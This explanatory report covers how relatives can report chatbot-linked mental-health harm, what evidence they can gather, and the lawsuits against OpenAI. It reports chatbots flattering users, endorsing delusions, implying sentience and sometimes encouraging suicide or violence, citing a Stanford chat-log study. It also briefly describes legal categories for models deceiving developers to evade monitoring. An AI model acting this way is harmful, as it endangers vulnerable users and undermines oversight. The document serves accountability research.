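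The FTC accepts complaints from relatives, and the wife could file one in a few minutes. The agency designed the process for reporting fraud and bad business practices. According to an archived FTC page, the agency's website has asked people for their contact details, the type of product, information about the company, and the amount, date and method of payment. The wife may have no payment to report. The mother in the Utah complaint had not paid ChatGPT any money, according to the record of that complaint.

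The FTC says it cannot resolve individual reports, though it offers advice on what to do next. It adds the complaint to a database it shares with other law-enforcement bodies, which it says may use the complaint in an investigation or a court case. Only organisations with civil, criminal or regulatory enforcement powers can apply for access, according to the FTC's *Privacy Act Statement*. OpenAI would not normally find out what the wife had written, and she would probably never learn whether anyone had read it.

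The FTC received few complaints of this kind in 2025. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 against the major AI companies. Gizmodo's request produced 93 about ChatGPT over roughly a year, including some about trouble cancelling subscriptions and bad advice on cleaning a washing machine. With numbers this small, a few dozen well-written complaints from families might stand out.

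Of the eight complaints that Gizmodo printed, only the one from Utah came from a relative. Some of the others would be hard for an official to use. A person in North Carolina accused the company of stealing a "soulprint". A complaint from Washington state was presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. The Utah mother's account is short and clear by comparison, and it identifies two pieces of dangerous advice, but it is unverified. The FTC had removed the names, so Gizmodo could not check any of the complaints.

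The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had also announced an investigation in September 2025, which led a law firm to request its records on AI-related harm to children. But the FTC chooses what to investigate. A wife's complaint might help persuade it that a problem is widespread, but is much less likely to prompt an inquiry into what happened to her husband.

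### State attorneys general

Each US state has an attorney general, who takes complaints from consumers and can investigate and sue companies. Several have recently begun to focus on AI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It opens by referring to OpenAI's web page for parents.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. The states had coordinated, and long passages of the suits are identical. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those about teenagers and social media that the states had just settled with Meta. A mother whose teenage son had the same symptoms might therefore get more attention than a wife.

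If the wife lives in one of these states, her account might be relevant to a case her attorney general already has, and the court can order OpenAI to produce documents. I would therefore put the attorney general ahead of the FTC.

States have also passed laws on chatbots, but these mostly create duties for companies. California's law on companion chatbots took effect at the start of 2026. It requires providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, to limit harmful content and to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Washington and Oregon passed similar disclosure rules in 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. Disclosure would not help the wife much, because her husband knows he is talking to an AI but thinks it is conscious.

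### California's portal for critical safety incidents

California also has an official portal where members of the public can report AI incidents confidentially, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. (Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.) Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a report has to include:

- the date of the incident
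- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The second item is the difficult one, because the wife's case would have to be one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law recognises.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has done that in this case.

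The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Harm to a woman's husband alone would not meet that threshold. The law also counts only certain causes, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a model that evades control.

**Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.** This category probably does not cover delusional spirals, even though people in them sometimes talk about helping the chatbot escape. A man in upstate New York, whom Michigan Public calls James, spent $900 on computer equipment trying to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, but the model was still answering messages on the company's service as usual. Lost sleep is also unlikely to count as bodily injury.

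**Deception of the developer.** This category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The chatbot may have misled her husband about being conscious, but the category covers only deception of the developer.

The case fails all four tests, and it would probably still fail if he died, because a death counts only if one of these other things caused it. The wife can still submit a report, but she would have to explain why the incident qualifies, and she has no good answer.

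The office may then choose not to read the report. The statute does not require the office to reply to the person who reported, and reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, so an unreviewed report would not be included. The portal may well be useful for the disasters legislators had in mind, but it was a mistake to expect much from it in cases like this one.

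### The European Union's AI Act

In the EU, the wife would have a right to complain without being the person affected. Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 of the AI Act has let anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules. The authority must take complaints into account and can demand documents from a provider, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

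A relative would still need to identify a breach of the EU AI Act, and no rule in the act forbids a chatbot from agreeing with a man who hasn't slept. Two provisions come close. Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. This would be hard to prove from a few messages seen over someone's shoulder. The act also requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with an AI, but this requirement has the same weakness as the American disclosure laws.

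The rules on serious incidents apply to providers. Serious incidents include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Sleepless nights probably wouldn't qualify, but a stay in a psychiatric hospital might. The reporting duty for high-risk systems will take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and a general chatbot usually wouldn't be classed as high-risk.

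Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty. Since August 2025 they have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, a provider has 15 days to make a first report of serious harm to health, and 10 days for a death.

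A provider can only report harm it knows about. If the husband went into hospital, the company might first learn of it from his wife's letter. She therefore has a reason to write even if she expects no useful answer, because the company could not easily claim later that it did not know.

### Britain, Japan and Australia

In Britain, people who respond to *Safer Socials*, a survey on chatbots by the charity Global Action Plan, must say whether they are describing their own experience or that of a friend or relative. The charity may quote answers anonymously in its publications. It also warns that it must tell the authorities if it is concerned about someone's immediate safety, which might either reassure or deter a wife. The online-safety regulator, Ofcom, also accepts complaints from the public but does not settle individual ones.

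Japan has little that could serve as a Karoshi Hotline for AI. Its 2025 AI law lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law has no penalties and sets up no complaints procedure for families. A relative can call the national consumer hotline, an older service for all kinds of products. Its local advisers can try to negotiate with a company but cannot force it to cooperate.

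Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, opened its *AI Harms Register* in March 2026. The group mentions suicides among the harms that concern it but addresses the form to people who have experienced harm themselves. Someone who has died by suicide cannot fill it in, so it would make sense to explicitly invite relatives to report.

### Public databases

The AI Incident Database catalogues published reports, mostly news articles, and its editors decide what to add. The wife has no article to send, so she would first have to interest a journalist. That would mean making her husband's illness public while he denied being ill.

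The OECD's monitor uses software to compile press reports, and the details of individual cases can be lost when one entry summarizes many. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (OECD, 2025) is a single entry covering dozens of cases reported by medical professionals, along with suicides and a murder.

The software also classifies some events oddly. OECD's *AI System in Japan Prevents Suicides at Train Stations and Commercial Buildings* describes cameras that alert security staff to people who may be at risk and have reportedly helped prevent at least two suicide attempts. The monitor classified this as an AI incident, with the explanation that preventing harm is "a positive form of harm". A count of the monitor's entries is therefore an imperfect measure of how much damage AI is doing.

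These databases are still useful to researchers who want to know what has been in the news, but they can do very little for a family whose story hasn't made the news.

### What providers offer relatives

The company that runs the chatbot is the obvious place to complain, because it has the conversations and could change how the chatbot responds. The Utah mother's search for a telephone number suggests how hard it can be to reach the company. ChatGPT users can flag a bad answer from inside the conversation, but the wife would need access to her husband's account. She can write to customer support, but the company would then have to work out which account was his, and it has good reason not to discuss one adult's private conversations with another.

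OpenAI looks for signs of distress itself, but it started late. At first, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. A report from a user's wife could help such a team decide which conversations to read first.

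OpenAI's family features send warnings to relatives but give them no way to send a report back. With parental controls, a parent can link their account to a teenager's, restrict how the teenager uses ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. Trusted Contact likewise alerts a person the user has named.

Neither feature would help this wife. Parental controls do not apply because her husband is an adult. The trusted contact feature would require him to have named her, and it responds to talk of suicide or self-harm, so a man happily discussing consciousness with a chatbot at four in the morning might never trigger it.

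Many cases probably never reach any of these channels. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week, while the Human Line Project has collected fewer than 450 stories in total. Many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, and "possible signs" is a loose category. But if the chatbot had made things worse for even one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people.

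### The channels compared

The table assumes that the husband is alive, adult and unwilling to complain.

| Channel | Can the wife file? | What she needs | Who reads it | Can anyone compel the provider to answer? | What she hears back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | Yes | Her story, and a chat log if she has one | Project staff and researchers | No | Support from other families, perhaps an introduction to a lawyer |
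| Lawyer or legal nonprofit | She can ask for help, but usually cannot sue for him | Dates, evidence, proof of harm | Lawyers | Yes, a court can after a suit begins | Whether they will take the case |
| FTC | Yes | Details of the company, product and any payment | FTC staff and other law-enforcement bodies | Yes, if the FTC investigates | General advice |
| State attorney general | Yes | A description of the problem and the company | State officials | Yes, through an investigation or lawsuit | Varies by state |
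| California portal | Yes, but her case does not qualify | Reasons why it is a critical safety incident | Possibly nobody | Not as a result of her report | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act complaint | Yes | Grounds to think someone broke the act | A market surveillance authority | Yes | No right to a decision |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, in practice with a published report | A news article or similar | Volunteer and staff editors, then the public | No | A public entry, if the editors accept it |
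| OECD monitor | No, it draws on news coverage | Press attention | The public | No | Nothing |
| Provider's customer support | Yes | Enough detail to identify the account | Company staff | No | Perhaps a reply, but not his conversations |
| Parental controls | No, they send alerts to parents | A linked teenager's account | Not applicable | No | Nothing, because he is an adult |
| Trusted Contact | No, it sends warnings to a chosen person | Her husband's decision to name her | Not applicable | No | A short warning, if he mentions suicide or self-harm |

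## What a relative can establish without access to the AI system

A relative can often find out what a chatbot wrote to someone and how that person changed over the same weeks. It is harder to find out why the chatbot wrote it, because the provider has the relevant records, and harder still to prove that the conversation caused the harm.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence is what the relative saw, some is in the user's account and devices, and the rest is with the provider.

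The wife whose husband talks to a chatbot all night can still note, without his password, when he goes to bed, what he spends, whom he has stopped seeing and how many hours he is on his phone. Her notes can show that he changed, roughly when, and how badly, but not what the chatbot wrote or that it caused the change. Mania keeps people awake and makes them talkative, so a man who was becoming manic for some other reason might also spend his nights chatting. Her memory will probably also shift after a crisis, when earlier events start to look like warnings. Notes she dated at the time, bank statements and texts to friends are better evidence than what she remembers later.

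The husband's chatbot account would show her exactly what he and the chatbot wrote, along with his settings, any instructions he had given it, and a record of payments. ChatGPT's export file records the time of each message and the model that wrote it, whereas PDF copies have no timestamps, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Timestamps would let her check the log against her notes. If she wrote down that he was up until five and the log has messages until 4:50, each record supports the other, much as the company's time cards supported the Hiraokas' calendar.

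A long log can also show a change over time. Austin Gordon's death led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. 404 Media traced his chats with ChatGPT back to early 2023, when he mainly used it for silly stories and jokes. In February 2024 he tested it with a declaration of love, and it answered that it appreciated him too. After he went through a break-up, it told him in 2025 that he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do". OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, in between, which may explain the warmer tone. But Gordon was also now grieving rather than joking, so a relative can't separate the two explanations from the log alone.

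Families can easily lose this evidence. A user may delete the chats, and OpenAI says that deletion is permanent. A grieving family may reset the phone or close the account before anyone thinks to look. Exporting everything first is safer.

The provider's internal records could help explain why the chatbot replied as it did. Safety flags are important in a lawsuit because they can help show whether the company knew that someone was in danger. Routine deletion can destroy these records, and a model may be hard to test once the provider retires it. American companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to keep the relevant records, so a lawyer's letter in the first few weeks may save some of them.

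### The Stanford study of 19 chat logs

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have shown how much outsiders can learn from chat logs alone. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they collected logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their relatives. Some participants came through an online survey and others through the Human Line Project. The team excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions. This left 19 people, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. One participant accounted for 121,415 of the messages.

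The researchers read samples and listed 53 things that a user or a chatbot might do in a message, which they later cut to 28. They wrote a description of each, with examples. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each description fitted, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was seven for most descriptions and nine for those about harm.

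The researchers checked the software by labelling 560 messages themselves, with three people labelling each message without seeing the software's labels. The software's labels matched the majority's 78% of the time. It flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected and missed eight that the majority accepted, so nearly all its errors were false alarms. Of the 280 messages that the researchers had picked at random, the software flagged 49 and the majority flagged 25. Its counts may therefore be about twice as high as human readers' counts would be, though this varies by behaviour.

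| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Flagged messages in the check that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the user or endorsed their views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it did not have | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

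On average across the participants, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages, and the check suggests this figure is roughly right. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. Users expressed delusions in only 15.5% of their own messages. The difference might mean that the chatbots were encouraging the users' delusions, but the chatbots' replies may also have been longer, with more room for a false claim.

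Every participant expressed friendship or love for the chatbot and wrote to it as if it were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point.

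Two researchers read every user message that the software had flagged for suicide or violence. They confirmed 69 of 81 about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence. The table shows how often each kind of chatbot reply appeared within the next three messages. More than one kind could appear, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
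|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives the figure for encouragement of violence as 17% in one passage but 33.3% in its chart and online summary. The 17% is probably the figure for discouragement, copied into the wrong sentence.

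One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. He was apparently the same participant who thought OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

This case is alarming, but the percentages in the table are less certain than they look. The two researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not the chatbots' replies. In the earlier check, humans confirmed only three of the ten messages that the software had flagged as helping with violence, and three of ten for self-harm. Only three participants had five or more suicidal messages and only two had five or more violent ones, so a few people may account for most of these results.

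### What the logs cannot show

The study can't show how common such exchanges are. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm and then dropped the logs without delusions, so delusions were bound to be frequent in the rest. They also didn't compare these logs with those of ordinary users, so they can't rule out that chatbots flatter people nearly as much in harmless conversations.

It also can't show what caused what. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write them. The researchers had no diagnoses or medical records, and chat logs begin only when someone opens the chatbot, so the logs are a poor guide to how ill the person already was. Some participants had supplied only one conversation. Of the messages whose model is known, 81% came from GPT-4o and 12% from GPT-5, which is too little GPT-5 data to compare the two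 or to judge the models people use now.

The researchers have published their software, so a family's lawyer could use it to search a log of thousands of pages for passages about self-harm. A person would still have to read those passages, since the researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human reading.

### Getting the chats after a death or during an illness

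It is simplest if the user agrees. Someone who has recovered from a breakdown can export their own chats and hand them over.

After a death, families often depend on finding an unlocked device. *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* (Bennett, 2025) reported that Adam Raine's father found his son's conversations by searching the son's iPhone. If the phone is locked and nobody knows the passcode, the family has to ask the provider for the conversations.

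American law lets a provider hand over the chats in some cases but does not make it easy to force it to do so. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of private messages, but in a 2017 case against Yahoo, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the act does not stop a provider from giving a dead person's e-mails to the estate's representatives. The ruling allowed Yahoo to share the e-mails but did not order it to, according to a guide on veda.ng, a personal website.

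Most states have also adopted a model law on digital property, RUFADAA. It gives priority to any online tool in which the user has named someone to have access, then to the user's will, and then to the provider's terms of service. According to veda.ng, ChatGPT has no such tool, and a will that mentions only Gmail would not cover it. Under OpenAI's terms, users own what they write, but a widow is given no way to download it. This is one writer's view of the law, and a court might treat a conversation with a chatbot differently from an email to another person. Still, it makes sense for people who want their family to have their chats to mention those chats in a will.

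The same model law covers people who are alive but incapacitated. A relative with power of attorney can get the content of messages if the document expressly allows it, and a court-appointed guardian generally needs the court's permission. Few people will have signed such a document before a sudden breakdown. Without one, privacy law protects the husband's conversations even from his wife. She might break the law by guessing his password, so she would be safer talking to a lawyer first.

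The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives living people a right to a copy of their data, but it does not apply to the data of the dead. Member states may make their own rules for that data, so a widow's rights depend on where she lives.

A court can override a provider's privacy objections. In newspapers' lawsuit over how OpenAI trained its models, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. In December 2025 the judge refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A family would be asking for far less material, but it needs one person's conversations, so the logs couldn't be anonymous.

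Some deleted chats may also survive. Responding to the newspapers' demands, OpenAI said it would keep limited user data from April to September 2025, under the control of a small legal and security team, solely to meet legal obligations. A family whose relative deleted chats in those months can ask about them through its lawyer.

### What the family lawsuits show about evidence

The main family lawsuits against a chatbot provider are now before one court in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's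 Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December.

The suits had begun in several counties. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the court found enough common questions of law and fact to handle the preliminary stages together. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits by Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who survived their delusional spirals, and families' suits over deaths. Coordination should let the lawyers seek evidence about GPT-4o's design once for everyone. But each family will still have to prove what happened to its own relative, and whether OpenAI is liable is still undecided.

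The suit by Adam Raine's parents shows how both sides can use the same chat log. In November 2025 OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading" of his chats showed it had not caused his death. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI could not explain the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes this reply and describes two other men who talked to ChatGPT for hours just before their suicides.

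The chatbot's messages between the hundred referrals and at the end matter more than the number of referrals, so timestamps are very valuable to a family. The earlier suicidal thoughts make the parents' case much harder, but the chatbot could still have made things worse. Japanese families faced a similar argument about workers with weak hearts.

OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. The company's terms barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for suicide or self-harm or from bypassing its protections. This defense resembles the Japanese employers' claim that workers had chosen to overwork. But a company that bans a use in its terms has evidently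 foreseen it, so "unforeseeable" is hard to believe. The claim that he bypassed the protections is stronger, and the family would need the log and probably the safety flags to answer it. OpenAI also argued that the family's claims are blocked by Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post.

Suzanne Adams's family and OpenAI are in dispute over access to the chat log itself. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her, Fortune (2025) reported. The family had recovered only some of Soelberg's chats. It wanted the most recent ones, which it believed might show how the chatbot pushed him towards violence, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history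 after user commits suicide*.

The estate alleges that OpenAI is withholding the complete chat history and citing a separate confidentiality agreement. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* adds that the company has no clear policy on users' data after death. OpenAI may have a legal reason to refuse, but it relied on the full chat history to defend itself against the Raines, so the party with the complete log can evidently benefit from choosing when to use it. Because Adams was not the user, rules that give a dead user's chats to that user's estate might not have helped her estate, although a court can still order OpenAI to produce them.

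In the newest cases, families who have the chat logs are analyzing them. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. On the back of one of Mathias's paintings is a line about how the "flourishing mind" suffers. The match is good evidence that the conversations had been on his mind, but weaker evidence that they caused his death. The word count also does not show who brought the subject up. Bernard and Hendrix list his case among four that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October 2026 and expected to join the San Francisco proceeding.

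The parents of Bowen Wan also sued that month. They allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). No court has tested the claim. Such a family has more evidence than most, because it can compare the advice in the log with pharmacy records, leftover tablets and the medical findings.

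How much evidence a family needs from the provider also depends on the legal claim. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, families can use the well-developed law on defective products, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains. A family can show that the screen displayed no adequate warning without access to the system. To show that the design was defective, the family's experts will probably need the provider's test results and design documents.

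### Why the same prompts may not give the same answers

If a relative types the same questions into the chatbot and gets the same answers, the log is more credible, but different answers prove very little.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply one time in 50, someone who asks 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of never seeing it. They would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

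The reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation. The longest conversation in the Stanford logs had 5,067 messages, and its last question might get a sensible answer in a new window. Even a complete copy of the visible conversation may not be enough to reproduce a reply. The researchers found that ChatGPT's export files contain messages hidden from the user that can influence the reply. The files also branch whenever a user edits a message or asks for a new answer. The researchers reasonably kept one branch of each conversation and left out the hidden messages for their purposes, but someone trying to reproduce a particular reply would need the rest.

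The provider may also have retired the model, or updated it without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, and withdrew the update within days. A family that tests the chatbot a year after a death is probably testing a different system, with different safeguards.

The provider could run a much better test if it had kept the original model, the hidden instructions and the user's stored memory. A court could order that test or let an independent expert run it. In the meantime, a relative should not experiment in the affected person's account, because new messages could alter what the chatbot has stored and mix with the evidence.

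### Which parts of an incident report a relative can fill in

The first seven rows of the table below are the compulsory fields in the OECD's proposed reporting format, and the next two are optional. The last four are system internals that an investigator would also want.

| Information | Can a relative supply it? | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Her own words |
| Description | Yes, though without the log she can describe only what she saw | Dated notes, chat log |
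| AI system's link to the incident | Yes, as an opinion; "contributing factor" is usually easier to defend than "direct cause" | Chat log, order of events |
| Reporter's identity and relation to the event | Yes | Her own knowledge |
| Supporting material | Yes | Notes, bank statements, medical records, exported chats |
| Severity | Yes | Hospital letters, death certificate |
| Type of harm | Yes | Her own observation, a doctor's opinion |
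| Name of the AI system | Usually | App, payment record |
| Version of the AI system | Sometimes | Export file; a PDF may not have it |
| Stored memory | Partly, with access to the account | Account settings |
| Hidden instructions | No | Provider |
| Safety flags and what staff did about them | No | Provider |
| Server logs | No | Provider |

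## Errors, gaps and costs in reports made by relatives

A relative can fill in most of an incident report and still be wrong. No published study seems to have measured how often relatives are right when they blame an AI system, but researchers have checked similar reports in hospitals, drug safety and psychiatry. In those fields, relatives notice real harm that professionals miss, but they also raise many false alarms. They are better at noticing that someone has changed than at explaining why.

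### Family calls in English hospitals

In England, the family of a hospital patient can ask a different medical team for an urgent review if they think the patient is getting worse and the ward staff are not responding. This right is part of Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after her parents had told staff they were worried. Patients and staff can call too. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the figures from September 2024 to March 2026:

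| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

A family's call about acute deterioration was half as likely to be right as a staff call, but more likely to be right than a patient's. Families made five times as many calls as staff, so they still identified more than twice as many cases.

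Some of the other 71% of family calls were justified. Across all callers, 37% of the calls that did not involve acute deterioration raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and another 37% were about communication or discharge plans. A family could notice a real problem but misidentify it. In 42% of the calls that did involve deterioration, however, the reviewing team gave advice but made no changes.

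Hospitals use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 1,816 of these (81%) the score was too low to trigger a review. After 1,248 of these low-score calls, doctors moved the patient to more specialised care or changed the treatment. These figures include calls from patients and staff, and nobody knows what would have happened without the calls, but people at the bedside often seem to notice things that the scores don't reflect.

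Relatives were most important when the patient was a child. Of the 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under, families made 280, staff 43 and the patients none. The health service plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department in England by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

Instead of waiting for parents to call, staff in Melbourne were supposed to ask them, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before taking a child's vital signs. In *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (2025), Mills, Lin and colleagues analysed nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children. Of the children whose parent or carer expressed worry, 6.9% went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. Worry predicted intensive care better than any single abnormal vital sign. In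 about 19% of cases, the worry came before any abnormal vital sign, typically by more than seven hours.

Even so, about 93% of the children with a worried parent did not go into intensive care. Many of those parents may still have been right that their child was getting worse, since most sick children recover on an ordinary ward. The parents' answers may also have affected the result, because staff followed up their concerns and could have sent some children to intensive care sooner. Staff recorded an answer for only 24,239 of 73,845 eligible children, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025). If they asked more often when a child looked ill, the results may not hold for the children with no recorded answer.

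A doctor can examine a patient within minutes of a family's call, but checking whether a chatbot has harmed someone takes longer. The hospital families also only had to say that the patient was getting worse, without naming a cause.

### Side effects of medicines

People who report a side effect have to name a cause. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected reactions to medicines, and since 2005 it has accepted them nationwide from patients, parents and carers. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 of their reports with 20,949 from health professionals over the same two years.

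A little under 60% of the reports from both patients and professionals described a serious reaction. Patients listed more symptoms per report, gave more detail and said more about how the reaction had affected their lives. Professionals more often reported deaths and hospital admissions. When the researchers added the patients' reports to the professionals', they found 47 serious reactions that the official product information did not mention. Some possible links that had stood out in the professionals' reports alone no longer did so in the combined data, but a larger number stood out only after the reports were combined.

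A regulator can learn from patients' reports even if some patients are wrong about a drug, because it looks for drugs and symptoms that occur together more often than chance would explain. Families' reports about chatbots could be useful in the same way, even if many were mistaken. If dozens of unconnected families reported that the same chatbot had told someone to stop taking their medication, that would be worth investigating before anyone had proved a single case. But publicity can also produce similar reports, so it would matter whether the families had all read the same news story.

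### Signs of mental illness

Relatives and patients often disagree about mental illness. *Assessment of Adult Psychopathology* (Achenbach, Krukowski and colleagues, 2005) combined studies in which adults and someone who knew them both rated the adults' problems. The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.68 for drug and alcohol use, but only 0.43 for problems such as anxiety and depression and 0.44 for problems such as aggression. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

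The likely reason is that relatives can see signs of drinking, such as empty bottles, but can't see hopelessness. Sophie Rottenberg's parents, for instance, knew she was ill but didn't know what she was telling ChatGPT. A low correlation does not show whose report was wrong, though. Someone in a manic episode may sincerely report feeling wonderful, and in that case the relative is probably the better witness.

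Japan's compensation system allows another rough comparison. Yukawa and colleagues report that officials recognize about 50% of claims for suicide and 30% for mental disorders. Families file the suicide claims, while living workers file most of the others, so officials seem to accept relatives' claims more often. This doesn't prove that relatives are more accurate, because a suicide is usually a more severe case and families who expect to lose may not file.

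### Interviews with relatives after a suicide

Researchers who study suicide often rely on relatives, because they cannot question the person who died. In a "psychological autopsy", they interview family and friends, read any medical records, and judge what was wrong. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (Cavanagh et al., 2003) reviewed dozens of these studies. In those with a control group, researchers typically diagnosed a mental disorder in about 90% of the people who died by suicide and 27% of the controls.

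The gap is probably too wide for bias to explain all of it, but the relatives and usually the interviewers knew how the person had died, which could affect both the answers and the diagnosis. Hjelmeland and colleagues (2012) argued in *Psychological autopsy studies as diagnostic tools* that relatives cannot reliably answer many of the questions a diagnosis requires, because they are about what someone else was thinking and feeling. This criticism applies less to things a relative could see, such as whether the person had stopped going to work.

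Grieving people also look for a cause and may settle on the wrong one. In a 1958 study by the psychologist Denis Stott, mothers of children with Down's syndrome recalled more emotional shocks during pregnancy than other mothers did. The following year, researchers in Paris showed that the condition comes from an extra chromosome, which is nearly always present from conception. The shocks may have been real, but they could not have caused it. The mothers had probably searched their memories harder because they wanted an explanation.

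A family that has read about lawsuits against OpenAI may search a chat log for proof that the chatbot was to blame and overlook evidence of an older illness. A family can also make the opposite mistake, as Rottenberg's parents did when they attributed her anxiety to her job search. Grief can affect which passages a family picks out, so an investigator should read the whole log.

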